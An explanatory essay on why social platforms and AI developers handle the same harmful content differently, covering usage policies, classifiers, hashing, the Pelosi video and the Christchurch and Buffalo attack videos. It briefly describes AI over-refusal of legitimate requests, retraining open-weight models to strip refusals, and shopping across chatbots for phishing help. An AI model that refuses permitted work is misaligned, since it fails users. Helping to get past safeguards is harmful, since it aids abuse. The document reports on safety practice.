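# Why companies treat the same harmful content differently, and what this means for AI usage policies

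## How a company's rule becomes a decision

Content moderation is deciding what people may publish or do through an online service. Social media platforms such as Facebook and Reddit moderate their users' posts. Developers of AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude moderate what people ask for and what the systems return. A *content policy* is a platform's rules on what users may post. A *usage policy*, also called an acceptable use policy, is an AI developer's rules on what people may use its models for. *Enforcement* is what a company does about a violation, such as removing a post, labeling it, showing it to fewer people or banning the account. A *refusal* is when an AI system declines to do what a user asks.

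The law requires companies to remove some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, but beyond that each company largely writes its own rules. Singhal, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, studied fourteen platforms and found that all of them banned certain kinds of abuse but did not agree on the rest. AI developers' safeguards also vary widely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). One company therefore often accepts a video, post or request that another rejects, and a person refused by one AI developer can take the same request to another.

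### One post on a platform

How a platform treats an image with a false headline about a danger to public health depends first on its written rules. Platforms usually publish terms of service, a legal contract that users rarely read, and community guidelines, which explain the rules in plain language. If neither covers false health claims, the image normally stays up.

If a rule does cover the image, the platform still has to find it. A *classifier*, an automated system that sorts content into allowed and not allowed, can estimate from the picture and its text whether the post breaks a rule. The platform can also compute a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the hashes of files it has already judged (some companies share these hashes with each other). Or a user may report the post. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in *Detecting violations* that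 its technology removes the vast majority of violating content before anyone reports it, but that share gives little information about violations that both the software and users missed.

Software can struggle to identify copies of harmful content. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes three versions of a misleading health image: the original, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. A person can easily see the difference. If software accepts only very close matches, it will miss the screenshot, but allowing more variation will cause it to delete the image with the true headline.

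After a platform finds a post that may break its rules, it must decide what to do with it. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. Meta has more than 15,000 reviewers. Each works through a queue and can pass hard cases to specialists, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Suspected bullying often goes to a person because it depends on the relationship between the people involved. The meaning of a slur also depends on the speaker, who may be using it as an attack or with pride. Reddit relies instead on volunteers, who can add rules for their own communities, so treatment can differ even within a single platform.

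Removal is only one possible outcome. Singhal and colleagues separate hard moderation, which removes content or accounts, from soft moderation, which leaves them up with a warning or limits their reach. Reddit, for example, "quarantined" r/NoNewNormal, a forum opposed to masks and vaccines, so visitors had to click past a warning page to read it. Two platforms with the same rule could find the same post and still respond differently.

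### One request to an AI product

Now take someone who asks a chatbot for an email that imitates a bank in order to collect passwords. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs Claude, forbids phishing by name. (The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, an analysis of the document.)

That rule applies to the user. Developers must separately train the model to act in line with it, and much of that work happens before anyone uses the model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, calls the rules for the model a model behaviour policy and notes that these are generally broader than the rules for users. Many developers, for example, train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate rude text. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how policy staff work with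 the teams that train the model so that it learns to decline harmful requests. Staff then test it before release on clear violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations.

The model may refuse the phishing request on its own. Anthropic also runs classifiers that scan the exchange as it happens. These are built from Claude models, and each detects a particular kind of harm. If one detects an attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's software can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Anthropic also compares the hashes of images uploaded to its own products with databases of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a similar scan of prompts, answers and uploads in ChatGPT, after which the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply.

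A single message often reveals little, so both companies also monitor accounts over time. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns that no single exchange would show, such as an automated influence campaign. At OpenAI, trained staff read flagged conversations in context. They may ban the user and the user's other accounts, and they notify the police when they see an imminent and credible risk to others, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Users can appeal.

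A refusal does not mean the user broke a rule. Anthropic's policy states this about its real-time blocks, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* makes the same point about the notices users see while an extra check runs. Filters can catch more than the policy forbids, which causes *over-refusal*, the refusal of legitimate requests. Anyone who infers a developer's rules from what its chatbot declines will therefore sometimes get them wrong.

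### Apps, APIs and open weights

Many people use a model through another company's product instead of the developer's own. That company's software sends requests to the model and receives the answers through an *API* (application programming interface). A travel agency's chatbot may work this way. Anthropic applies one usage policy to its apps and its API, but it may know much less about who is asking over the API, because the requests come through the agency, which is the one that knows the customers. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises businesses to consider giving each of their users an ID and lets them decide whether to pass the IDs on.

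This affects what a developer can do about misuse. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts API requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly crosses the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. If the customer attaches a stable code to each end user, OpenAI can block one person instead. The code is optional, though, and a blocked person can return under a new account unless the customer prevents it. Klyman raised the possibility that some companies enforce their policies less strictly over the API than in their chatbots, which have more users, but left this for later research.

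An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places closed systems, API access and open release on a single spectrum. Unless the release is open, the developer can still update filters, watch how people use the model or shut it down. Once the developer releases the weights, it can do none of this to the copies people have downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access.

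The company therefore has to do its checking before release. OpenAI's staff retrained the larger model for dangerous biological and cyber tasks, as an attacker might. They concluded that even then it stayed below the level the company classes as "High" capability.

Open-weight developers still write rules. In Klyman's sample of 30 developers with usage policies, those with open weights prohibited more uses on average (24.5) than those with closed models (20). One explanation Klyman offers is that a developer gives up little by prohibiting a use when it cannot enforce the rule against individuals. Businesses tend to obey the rules out of legal caution, but the rules have little force against a private person with a downloaded copy.

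### Wording, detection and incentives

Companies may treat the same content differently because the wording of one company's rule covers it and another's does not. Even when both rules cover the content, only one company may find it. Companies also have different incentives. Revenue, legal liability, political pressure and reputation all affect whether a company acts on what it has found.

Incentives also shape the rules and the means of detection, so the causes overlap. Klyman found that 26 of the 30 usage policies explicitly ban misinformation, but only 21 explicitly ban content harmful to children. Klyman reads this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The inference is weaker than it looks, because all 30 policies also ban illegal content in general, which includes child sexual abuse material.

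Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a clearer case. In 2026, customers' objections led the company to change who holds the evidence of misuse and who reads it. Anthropic had begun to keep business customers' data for 30 days, because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and nobody can connect them without the logs. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult to accept. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 of them on a system in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage and the automated alerts go to the customer's staff.

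An outcome alone does not reveal which cause was at work. For any one kind of harmful content,

share acted on = share the rule covers × share found × share of finds acted on,

where the share found is a share of what the rule covers. Suppose that two imaginary platforms each carry 10,000 harmful posts of the same kind.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the rule covers | 90% (9,000) | 45% (4,500) |
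| Share of those found | 50% (4,500) | 90% (4,050) |
| Share of finds acted on | 80% (3,600) | 90% (3,645) |
| Share of all posts acted on | 36% | about 36% |

A and B each remove 36% of the posts, but that figure hides a difference in how they get there. A has a broad rule and misses half of what it covers, while B has a narrow rule and enforces most of it. They would therefore need different remedies. If A found posts as well as B does, its share would rise to about 65%. Perfect detection would raise B's share only to about 40%, since more than half of the posts break no rule there. The two may also remove different posts. If their decisions were statistically independent, about 46% of the posts would come down on one platform and stay up on the other.

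Sometimes a company changes how it enforces its rules without changing the rules themselves. In March 2026 Meta began moving enforcement to newer AI systems while keeping its rules the same. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that in early tests the new systems caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did. If that holds up in daily use, Meta will remove more content under the same rules.

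Outsiders usually can't determine these factors for a real company. Meta warns in *Content actioned* against using the number of posts it acts on to measure how well it finds violations. If spammers post one malicious link ten million times and Meta deletes every copy, the count rises sharply even though Meta has become no better at finding violations.

The formula also leaves out the harmless posts that a company removes by mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put the share of correct removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was an error. A company can find more violations by letting its classifiers act on weaker evidence, but it will then remove more harmless posts too. Incentives also partly determine how much evidence it requires.

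### Hosting and generating

Platforms and AI developers are only partly comparable. A platform hosts what other people made, so if it deletes a video, the uploader can still take the file elsewhere. An AI system produces something new, so a refusal can keep the content from existing, at least until the user finds another tool. An AI developer can also have its system give a partial answer, whereas a platform can label, demote or delete a post but does not rewrite it. OpenAI, for example, aims to let ChatGPT discuss violence for historical or educational purposes while leaving out operational detail. Comparing two chatbots therefore requires judging how much help each gave, as well as whether it refused.

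Outsiders can also check whether a public post is still there, but a chat is usually visible only to the user and, within limits, the company. Other people can report a ChatGPT conversation to OpenAI if someone has shared it, but most of OpenAI's enforcement involves only the company and the user. Published figures do not supply the missing information. Klyman observed in 2024 that social media companies regularly release reports on their enforcement, while only 8 of 14 AI developers in one collection of transparency reports disclosed whether users could appeal. Researchers can send test requests to a chatbot and record the refusals, but this does not show how often the company warns or bans real users.

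### Policy gaps and exploitable gaps

A *policy gap* exists when one company accepts what another refuses. It is an *exploitable gap* if people can use it to get what the other company refused them, but many policy gaps can't be used this way. For example, Anthropic lets security professionals apply for adjusted safeguards through a verification programme, so it may accept work from them that another developer refuses to everyone. A criminal can't benefit from this difference without passing the check. The same is true of the tailored terms that Anthropic may agree with certain government customers. On social media, someone whose video Facebook deletes may find a small forum that allows it but still not reach the audience they wanted. Similarly, a weak AI model may accept a request but be unable to carry it out.

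An exploitable gap is not necessarily harmful. A nurse uses one when a chatbot wrongly refuses a question about dangerous drug doses and another gives a sound answer. Someone who tries different systems until one writes a phishing email is also using an exploitable gap.

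## Different written rules and the altered Pelosi video of 2019

On 22 May 2019 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spoke at a public event. Someone slowed a recording of it so that she seemed to slur her words, and a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted the result. The video soon had more than 2.5 million views on that page alone, and copies reached YouTube and Twitter (now X). All three companies knew about it, because reporters asked them about it that week, but one removed it, another kept it with warnings and the third left it alone.

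### What each company did in 2019

YouTube removed the video. In a statement quoted in a Washington Post story that NDTV reprinted, YouTube cited "clear policies that outline what content is not acceptable to post" but named none of them. YouTube was also deleting new copies as people posted them, according to Mother Jones' *Facebook has Shown 2.4 Million Users a Doctored Video of Nancy Pelosi* (2019). After Representative Adam Schiff asked the companies that summer to explain themselves, Google, which owns YouTube, identified the rule as its policy on deceptive practices, according to Kern's *Facebook, Google, Twitter Detail How to Address Deepfake Videos*.

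Facebook kept the video up and told the Post that it had no policy requiring "that the information you post on Facebook must be true". Two fact-checking groups that worked with Facebook had rated the video false, so the company showed it to fewer people, put links to the fact-checks beside it and added a pop-up for anyone about to share it. Users could still share it as often as they liked. Facebook took more than a day to label the video, a delay that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later called an "execution mistake", according to the Los Angeles Times (2020).

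Twitter declined to comment. Its rules allowed "inaccurate statements about an elected official" unless they involved election manipulation or voter suppression. Its media policy banned gore and adult content but did not mention deceptively altered video, according to *Manipulated Nancy Pelosi video may be a sign of things to come* (Ferran, Gallagher and Parkinson, 2019). The decision may have mattered less than it seemed, because by 31 July the slowed copy that Twitter had identified had only 797 views, according to The Hill's *Social media companies consider deepfake policy changes after Pelosi video* (2019). A montage of Pelosi's verbal stumbles, which President Trump had shared, had about 6.4 million views.

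YouTube prohibited deception, which covered the doctored video. Facebook treated the video as a falsehood for fact-checkers to rate, and their ratings could reduce a post's reach but not get the post removed. Twitter did not prohibit falsehoods about politicians.

A rule against impersonation probably would not have applied to the video, because such rules usually concern accounts that pose as someone else, and Politics WatchDog posted it under its own name. Satire was a more plausible defense. Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani, who had tweeted a link to the video and then deleted the tweet, called the video a "caricature". None of the companies gave satire as the reason for its decision in 2019, although Twitter told Schiff that any new rule would have to protect satire.

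### The rules of 2020

By February 2020, all three companies had published policy wording on manipulated media and said how it would apply to the Pelosi video. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces Facebook's text. Axios' *YouTube adjusts line on political misinformation* (2020) and the Los Angeles Times describe the other two.

| Company | When it would remove a manipulated video | What it would do with the Pelosi video |
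|---|---|---|
| Facebook | AI made the edit, and the edit would mislead people about which words the person said | Keep it, with fact-checks and less distribution |
| YouTube | The edit misleads users and may pose a risk of "egregious harm" | Remove it |
| Twitter | The edit is significant or the sharing deceptive, and the video could cause serious harm | Keep it, with a label |

The Pelosi video met neither of Facebook's conditions for removal, because she had said every word and slowing a recording takes no AI. Facebook confirmed to Reuters that it would not remove the video under the new rule (Raina, 2020). The rule also exempted satire and videos edited only to omit words or change their order. Twitter deliberately ignored how a video was altered. Its head of site integrity, Yoel Roth, said the company would look at the outcome, "not how it was achieved".

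Facebook defended labels by arguing that a video it removed would still be available elsewhere without a warning, according to Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient*. This argument from policy gaps holds that if other companies will host the video anyway, Facebook does more good by keeping it and explaining what is wrong with it. That works only if viewers take in the explanation. Monika Bickert, a Facebook executive, had argued in May 2019 that people were discussing the manipulation and not believing the video, according to Mack's *Facebook Says It Won't Take Down A Doctored Video Of Nancy Pelosi*. But Mother Jones found that most of the comments Facebook displayed prominently under the video treated it as real.

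### The rules in 2026

Meta has changed its approach most. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková) reports that in July 2024 the company stopped removing manipulated media as misinformation and began labeling it. Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. According to Meta (2026), users must disclose realistic video or audio that they have digitally created or altered, and the company puts an "AI info" label on content it detects as AI-generated.

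The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes two stronger Meta labels in *AI-Generated Video During the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). "High Risk" is for digitally altered media that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter, and "High Risk AI" is for such media altered with AI. A slowed video of a leading politician could qualify for the "High Risk" label. However, these labels do not automatically reduce a post's distribution. Fact-checkers' ratings did that in 2019, but Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending its US fact-checking program. If the Pelosi video appeared on Facebook in the US today, Meta might warn people about it but would probably do less to limit its spread than it did in 2019.

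X's summary rule has barely changed since Twitter announced it in February 2020. It forbids users to "deceptively share synthetic or manipulated media that are likely to cause harm", the same wording quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Twitter Just Released Its Plan To Deal With Deepfakes*. The longer version, in X's *Authenticity* (2025), covers edits to a video's "timing" that distort its meaning, which describes the Pelosi video well. The edit must also be capable of causing serious harm, endangering public safety or creating "widespread confusion on public issues". X says it might not act if it can't reliably tell whether media are misleading.

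YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* still prohibit some "technically manipulated content" that poses a serious risk of egregious harm, with possible exceptions for material in the public interest. However, AP reported in September 2025 that YouTube would let creators return if it had banned them under other COVID-19 and election misinformation policies that it no longer applies.

### How much the rules usually specify

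Manipulated media is only one narrow topic, but platforms still disagreed about it well after the Pelosi case. EU DisinfoLab (2023) found that they defined it differently and that only Facebook and TikTok mentioned artificial intelligence directly in their policies against disinformation.

*Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet* (Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of rules, from the 43 largest platforms that host users' content and operate mainly in English. These include Wikipedia, Etsy and Pornhub as well as the big social networks. In mid-2023 the researchers' software collected 8,514 pages containing keywords related to copyright, harmful speech or misleading content, and about 1,300 of them contained relevant text. The researchers marked each relevant passage by its purpose, such as justifying a rule, defining what it forbids or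 explaining how to appeal. One person coded each platform and a second checked the work.

All 43 platforms addressed copyright, harmful speech and misleading content, but only 21 defined what they moderate. Platforms mostly explained their rules through examples. Among passages describing forbidden or permitted content, definitions made up 7.5% for copyright, 6.6% for harmful speech and 2.3% for misleading content. These figures are probably low, because the coders generally counted a passage as an example unless it contained a phrase such as "we define". But they applied the same test to all three topics, so it is less likely to explain why misleading content had the lowest share.

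Facebook said in its standards, which Schaffner and colleagues quote, that it could not list all prohibited misinformation because "what is true one minute may not be true the next minute". It defined misinformation as a claim that an authoritative third party has found to be false, so readers can't tell whether a particular video breaks the rule without knowing what the third party will decide.

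The rules also include little about what users can do after a decision. Appeals took up 8.1% of the text on copyright but less than 2% of the text on each of the other topics. Only 17 platforms covered all the elements the researchers considered necessary: reasons, criteria, means of detection, responses and appeals. The researchers attribute some of the variation to law, because US copyright law gives platforms a procedure to follow, while platforms have much more freedom over misleading content.

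The Pelosi case looks typical in this respect, since it fell in the area where platforms define the least. But the study can't show how often two platforms would disagree about the same post, because Schaffner and colleagues recorded which elements each policy contained and did not examine enforcement.

Rules also change at different times. Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou (2023), in *Scope Creep*, a report for the Future of Free Speech project, traced the hate-speech policies of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube from each platform's beginnings. Early rules prohibited racist speech or the promotion of hatred. Later ones added harmful stereotypes, conspiracy theories and curses aimed at protected groups. The average number of protected characteristics, such as race or religion, more than doubled after 2010, and some platforms came to include veteran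 status or pregnancy. (Meta has since loosened its rules.)

Platforms can therefore change their rules in the same direction and still treat the same post differently for a while. If one bans a stereotype in 2018 and another does so in 2020, their rules differ for two years. Mchangama and colleagues suspect that advertisers, public criticism and governments pushed platforms to widen their rules, but they did not test this. They consider the expansion a mistake because it goes well beyond what international human rights law requires platforms to prohibit. Someone who favors broader rules could still accept their historical finding.

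### Where similar words give different results

Facebook's later behavior was predictable from the wording of its January rule. In summer 2020, another slowed video of Pelosi passed two million views on the platform. *Facebook labels a second manipulated video of Nancy Pelosi* (Holroyd, 2020) reports that Facebook labeled the video "partly false", reduced its distribution and left it up.

The order of events makes it less clear that the rule was the cause. More than seven months before it published the rule, Facebook had decided to keep the first video and had defended that decision as a balance between free expression and authenticity. It then wrote a rule that the video did not break, so the wording may have recorded a choice Facebook had already made for other reasons.

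The difference between YouTube and Twitter is harder to explain. By February 2020 both had rules against deceptive edits that risked harm, yet YouTube said it would remove the Pelosi video and Twitter said it would only label it. YouTube's phrase, "egregious harm", sounds like a higher bar than Twitter's "serious harm", so the wording doesn't seem to explain why YouTube would remove the video. The companies seem to have disagreed about how much damage it could do. When a rule depends on harm, the share of posts it covers, as used in the previous section's formula, is therefore partly a matter of judgment.

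Twitter did not follow its own prediction either. Roth had said that Twitter would label the first video and leave it up, but Twitter, YouTube and TikTok all removed the second after CNN asked about it, according to The Day's *Another fake Pelosi video goes viral on Facebook*. Molloy (2020), in *Twitter’s enforcement inconsistency undermines its efforts at policy reforms*, then found other copies still on Twitter, some labeled and some not, so Twitter had treated the same video in three ways under one rule. Molloy was writing for Media Matters, an advocacy group that monitors conservative media, but the observation was easy to check at the time. Twitter may have missed some copies, and its rule also left room for discretion, since it described what the company was "likely" or "very likely" to do.

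Press attention may have mattered too. TikTok's software had already flagged the second video as spam and limited its reach, but the company removed it under its synthetic media policy only after CNN contacted it.

Similar cases have occurred under the current rules. In June 2025 a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa, and the video received more than 700,000 views. Meta did not label it and defended that decision to the Oversight Board, which read the same rule and concluded that the video needed a "High Risk AI" label. In March 2026 X announced that it would suspend payments for 90 days to users who posted AI-generated war videos without disclosing the use of AI. 404 Media (2026) reported that X would not stop accounts from sharing such videos, although X's written rule bans deceptive synthetic media that could cause serious harm.

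To isolate the effect of wording, reviewers at two companies could judge the same posts twice, once under their own company's rule and once under the other's. If their decisions changed with the rule, wording would be responsible. If each group kept making the same decisions, the cause would more likely be how the company interprets words such as "harm", or what it wants to allow. The reviewers would need each company's full instructions, because the public rules can leave out a lot. The Oversight Board says its own decisions contain the only detailed public description of Meta's three labels.

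## Different detection and the Christchurch and Buffalo attack videos

The companies that disagreed about the Pelosi video had different rules on manipulated media, but nearly every large platform bans footage that a killer films during an attack. Two such videos, from Christchurch in 2019 and Buffalo in 2022, still reached large audiences on some services after others had removed them. Much of the difference between services came from how fast each company found the first copy and how well its software recognized later ones.

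### Christchurch, 2019

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. Rosen (2019), a Facebook vice president, gives the company's account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and the first report arrived 29 minutes after it began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, but by then it had about 4,000 views, and someone on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

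In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the Christchurch video as people tried to upload them and removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared. Of the copies it found, Facebook therefore blocked about 80% before they appeared. Nobody knows what share of all copies it found, because nobody counted the ones it missed.

Facebook's classifiers had missed the live broadcast. Rosen explained that a classifier needs many thousands of examples, and attacks filmed this way are rare. They also look like video games, and if the software flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers might miss a real attack. Facebook therefore depended on users' reports. But it gave fast review to recently ended broadcasts only if someone reported a suicide, and the people who reported this video chose other reasons, so their reports were handled more slowly.

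Once Facebook had a copy of the Christchurch video, it only needed to recognize the same footage again, but it found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people edited the video repeatedly to get past the company's software. Many others altered it without meaning to, by filming a television or recording their own screen, and some copies showed a browser's bookmarks toolbar.

Facebook's rule covered practically every copy of the footage, so it can't explain the 300,000 late removals. The company banned the footage even when people shared it to condemn the attack or as part of a news report, and The Independent's *New Zealand attack* quotes a spokesperson who said the company was also removing edited versions with no graphic content. In the formula from the first section, the failure was in the share of copies found.

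### How software recognizes a copy

Software makes a hash by running a file through a fixed calculation that turns it into a string of numbers. The platform repeats the calculation on each new upload and compares the result with the stored hash, so it doesn't have to keep the original video.

An exact hash, also called a cryptographic hash, depends on every bit of the file. Identical files always give the same hash, but if someone changes one pixel or saves the video in another format, the hash will be completely different. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) says that exact hashes therefore have very high precision (the share of matches that are correct) but low recall (the share of copies that the software matches). They are also quick to compute and take up little space.

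A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. PDQ, a widely used method for images, shrinks the picture to a small grayscale version, measures its broad pattern of light and dark, and records that pattern as 256 ones and zeros. Methods for video do something similar with a series of frames. To compare two images, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ:

distance = number of positions that differ; match if distance ≤ threshold.

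Two unrelated images differ at about 128 of the 256 positions on average. The company chooses the threshold, and the invented distances below show the effect of that choice.

| Upload | Distance from the original | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 30 | Threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | 6 | Match | Match | Match |
| Screen recording with a toolbar | 24 | Miss | Match | Match |
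| Copy filmed from a television | 68 | Miss | Miss | Match |
| Harmless video game | 62 | No match | No match | False match |

No threshold in this example matches all three copies without also matching the game. Two companies with identical rules and the same list of hashes could choose thresholds of 10 and 30, and so treat the screen recording differently. According to Thorley, perceptual hashes also take more computing power to make, store and search, which is harder on small companies.

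Some altered copies keep the original sound. After Christchurch, Facebook used experimental audio matching to find copies whose images had changed too much for its other tools to detect. Audio matching can also fail, for example if someone replaces the soundtrack.

### Buffalo, 2022

On 14 May 2022, a gunman who had modeled his attack on the one in Christchurch killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He broadcast the attack on Twitch, Amazon's streaming service, which ended the stream about two minutes after he shot the first person. By then the stream had run for 24 minutes, most of which he spent driving, and 22 to 28 people had watched some of it, according to The Root's summary of the New York Attorney General's *Investigative Report on the role of online platforms*.

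AP compared Twitch's two minutes with Facebook's 17 minutes in 2019, but the figures measure different things. Twitch's time is counted from the first shot, while Facebook's is the full length of the Christchurch broadcast, which ended before anyone had reported it to Facebook. Twitch was clearly faster, though the figures don't show by how much.

Its speed did little to limit how many people saw the video later. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a review by the UK communications regulator, found that millions of people saw the footage as it spread across services that included Facebook, TikTok, BitChute and the video host Streamable. Meta automatically removed about a million pieces of content related to the shooting, but the Attorney General's investigators still found the video 17 times on Reddit, seven times on Instagram and twice on Twitter, BuzzFeed News reported. These counts can't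 be used to rank the platforms, because they depend on how hard the investigators looked and how many people tried to post the video on each one.

Facebook told Ofcom that its users had mostly shared links to copies on other sites rather than the footage itself. A hash of a video doesn't match a link to it, so even if a platform blocks every upload, users can exploit the difference between companies by linking to copies on sites that don't block them. The smaller sites that hosted the copies were mostly outside the industry's hash-sharing scheme. Five days after the attack, Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative that alerts companies to terrorist material, had identified 105 unique copies of the video and the attacker's manifesto on 26 platforms.

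Detection was also limited in private channels, where many services let users report material but don't scan it automatically. People Ofcom interviewed believed that the footage had circulated in these channels, but said this would be difficult to prove.

The companies' rules still mattered a little. Twitter first said that it "may" remove material produced by attackers, and only later said that it was removing videos of the shooting, according to Fortune (2022).

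New York's governor and attorney general wanted something like a broadcaster's tape delay for live streams, according to Next TV's *N.Y. Governor, Attorney General Seek New Social Media Restrictions*. Rosen had rejected that idea in 2019. He argued that a delay wouldn't help because Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day, and that it would slow down the user reports the company relied on. His second argument is weaker for Christchurch, because nobody reported the video until the broadcast was over.

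### Passing a match from one company to another

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs the industry's hash-sharing scheme. It became an independent nonprofit after the Christchurch attack. Thorley was its director of technology. Every member must publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity.

Suppose Twitch finds an attack video. It hashes the video, labels the hash with the type of content and the attack, and adds it to GIFCT's database if the video meets the shared criteria. Twitch doesn't send the video or any information about the user. When someone uploads a copy to YouTube, YouTube hashes the upload, finds the match and decides what to do under its own rules. It can also record whether it agrees with the label, and other members can see that feedback.

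A hash match helps a company find the footage, but the company still decides whether to remove it. One member company may delete a news report that contains ten seconds of the footage while another keeps it. Sharing hashes can reduce differences in what companies find, but not differences in their rules.

The criteria also limit what members can share. At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. The Christchurch gunman belonged to neither, so GIFCT had to create a separate label for his video. It then widened the criteria to cover attackers who film their own violence, and later added manifestos.

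After Christchurch, GIFCT also set up an emergency protocol. In 2022 it applied when an attacker had livestreamed an attack, the footage showed murder or attempted murder, and copies were spreading on members' platforms or seemed certain to. GIFCT activated it about two hours after the Buffalo attack, alerted all members and opened the database to hashes of the footage. Over the next 25.5 hours, members added about 870 visually distinct items, 740 of them images and 130 videos. Two hours is fast when many companies have to be coordinated, but it was long enough for copies to reach sites outside the scheme.

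GIFCT replaced that protocol in September 2025 with a framework of three kinds of response. Only one, for content the attacker produced, opens the database to new hashes, and GIFCT's board must formally approve it. The other two let members exchange information when an attacker had a large online presence but filmed nothing, or when the facts are still unclear.

### The record so far

The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). They represent about 408,000 distinct items, including 329,000 images and 79,000 videos. The database grew by about 123,500 hashes in a year, but GIFCT (2025) reported the same number of distinct items at the end of 2024. Much of the growth may therefore have been new hashes for material already in the database, although members also remove entries, which could hide some new items.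 The Christchurch label covers 90,772 hashes and the Buffalo label 46,280. GIFCT attributes the continuing additions to people who keep making new versions to avoid detection.

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, up from 33 a year earlier. Seven joined, including TikTok, Snap and the AI developer Anthropic. X, one of the four founders, left to focus on its own safety work and no longer has access to the database. Membership doesn't mean that a company uses the database. GIFCT's list of members that have connected to it or are connecting includes neither TikTok nor Streamable, which joined in 2024.

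GIFCT activated its emergency framework 14 times in 2025, and two of those activations allowed members to share hashes. One, after a stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, produced 99 hashes. The other, after a stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow, produced 6,652.

These figures describe what members put into the system. In its hash-sharing chapters for 2024 and 2025, GIFCT does not report how many uploads matched or what members did about them, so we can't tell from the figures how much footage the database stopped. Thorley acknowledged in 2023 that counting hashes was only a start.

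The outside evidence is mixed. Some experts told Ofcom that the database and the emergency protocol had significantly reduced the spread of terrorist images and videos on members' platforms since Christchurch. But Ofcom also compared Buffalo with a shooting spree in Memphis, Tennessee, four months later, part of which the gunman broadcast on Facebook. GIFCT activated the same protocol both times, and the Buffalo footage spread much further. Ofcom concluded that the industry's response had played very little role in how far the footage spread and that a small group of committed supporters could make a large difference. The comparison shows that the protocol doesn't determine how far footage spreads, but it doesn't rule out an effect, since the Buffalo footage might have spread even further without the protocol.

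Companies also leave up material that others have reported to them. Tech Against Terrorism's *Beyond 10,000 URLs* describes how the organization's small team used keyword searches to find 10,000 web addresses with terrorist content in 30 days in late 2025, mostly on social media and archiving sites. The team alerted the companies, and 26.3% of the addresses were still online when the results were published. Tech Against Terrorism was arguing for more government funding, so it had a reason to emphasize the scale of the problem, and some of the alerts may have been only days old. Still, detection can't fully explain why a company keeps a page up after someone has reported it.

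### Who checks the database

Only GIFCT and members that have signed its information-sharing agreement can use the database. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it includes hashes of news footage, political speech or evidence of war crimes. Publishing the hashes would not solve this, because nobody can tell from a hash what the original showed. GIFCT doesn't store the originals, and members delete theirs when their retention periods end. After that, even the company that submitted a hash may be unable to check it.

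GIFCT defends its secrecy by arguing that it protects users' privacy and that GIFCT provides other forms of oversight. It publishes yearly figures, and in 2022 it reviewed a sample of the hashes for the first time. It also added information on how it handles questions and inaccuracies (GIFCT, 2022). GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* reports that researchers at START, a US consortium that studies terrorism, later examined the criteria with GIFCT and recommended ways to improve transparency and accuracy. Publishing the hashes could also expose the material and the people in it if someone could partly reconstruct the originals. GIFCT says on its website that nobody can reconstruct the original from a hash, but Thorley mentioned signs that AI systems could partly reverse some hashing methods.

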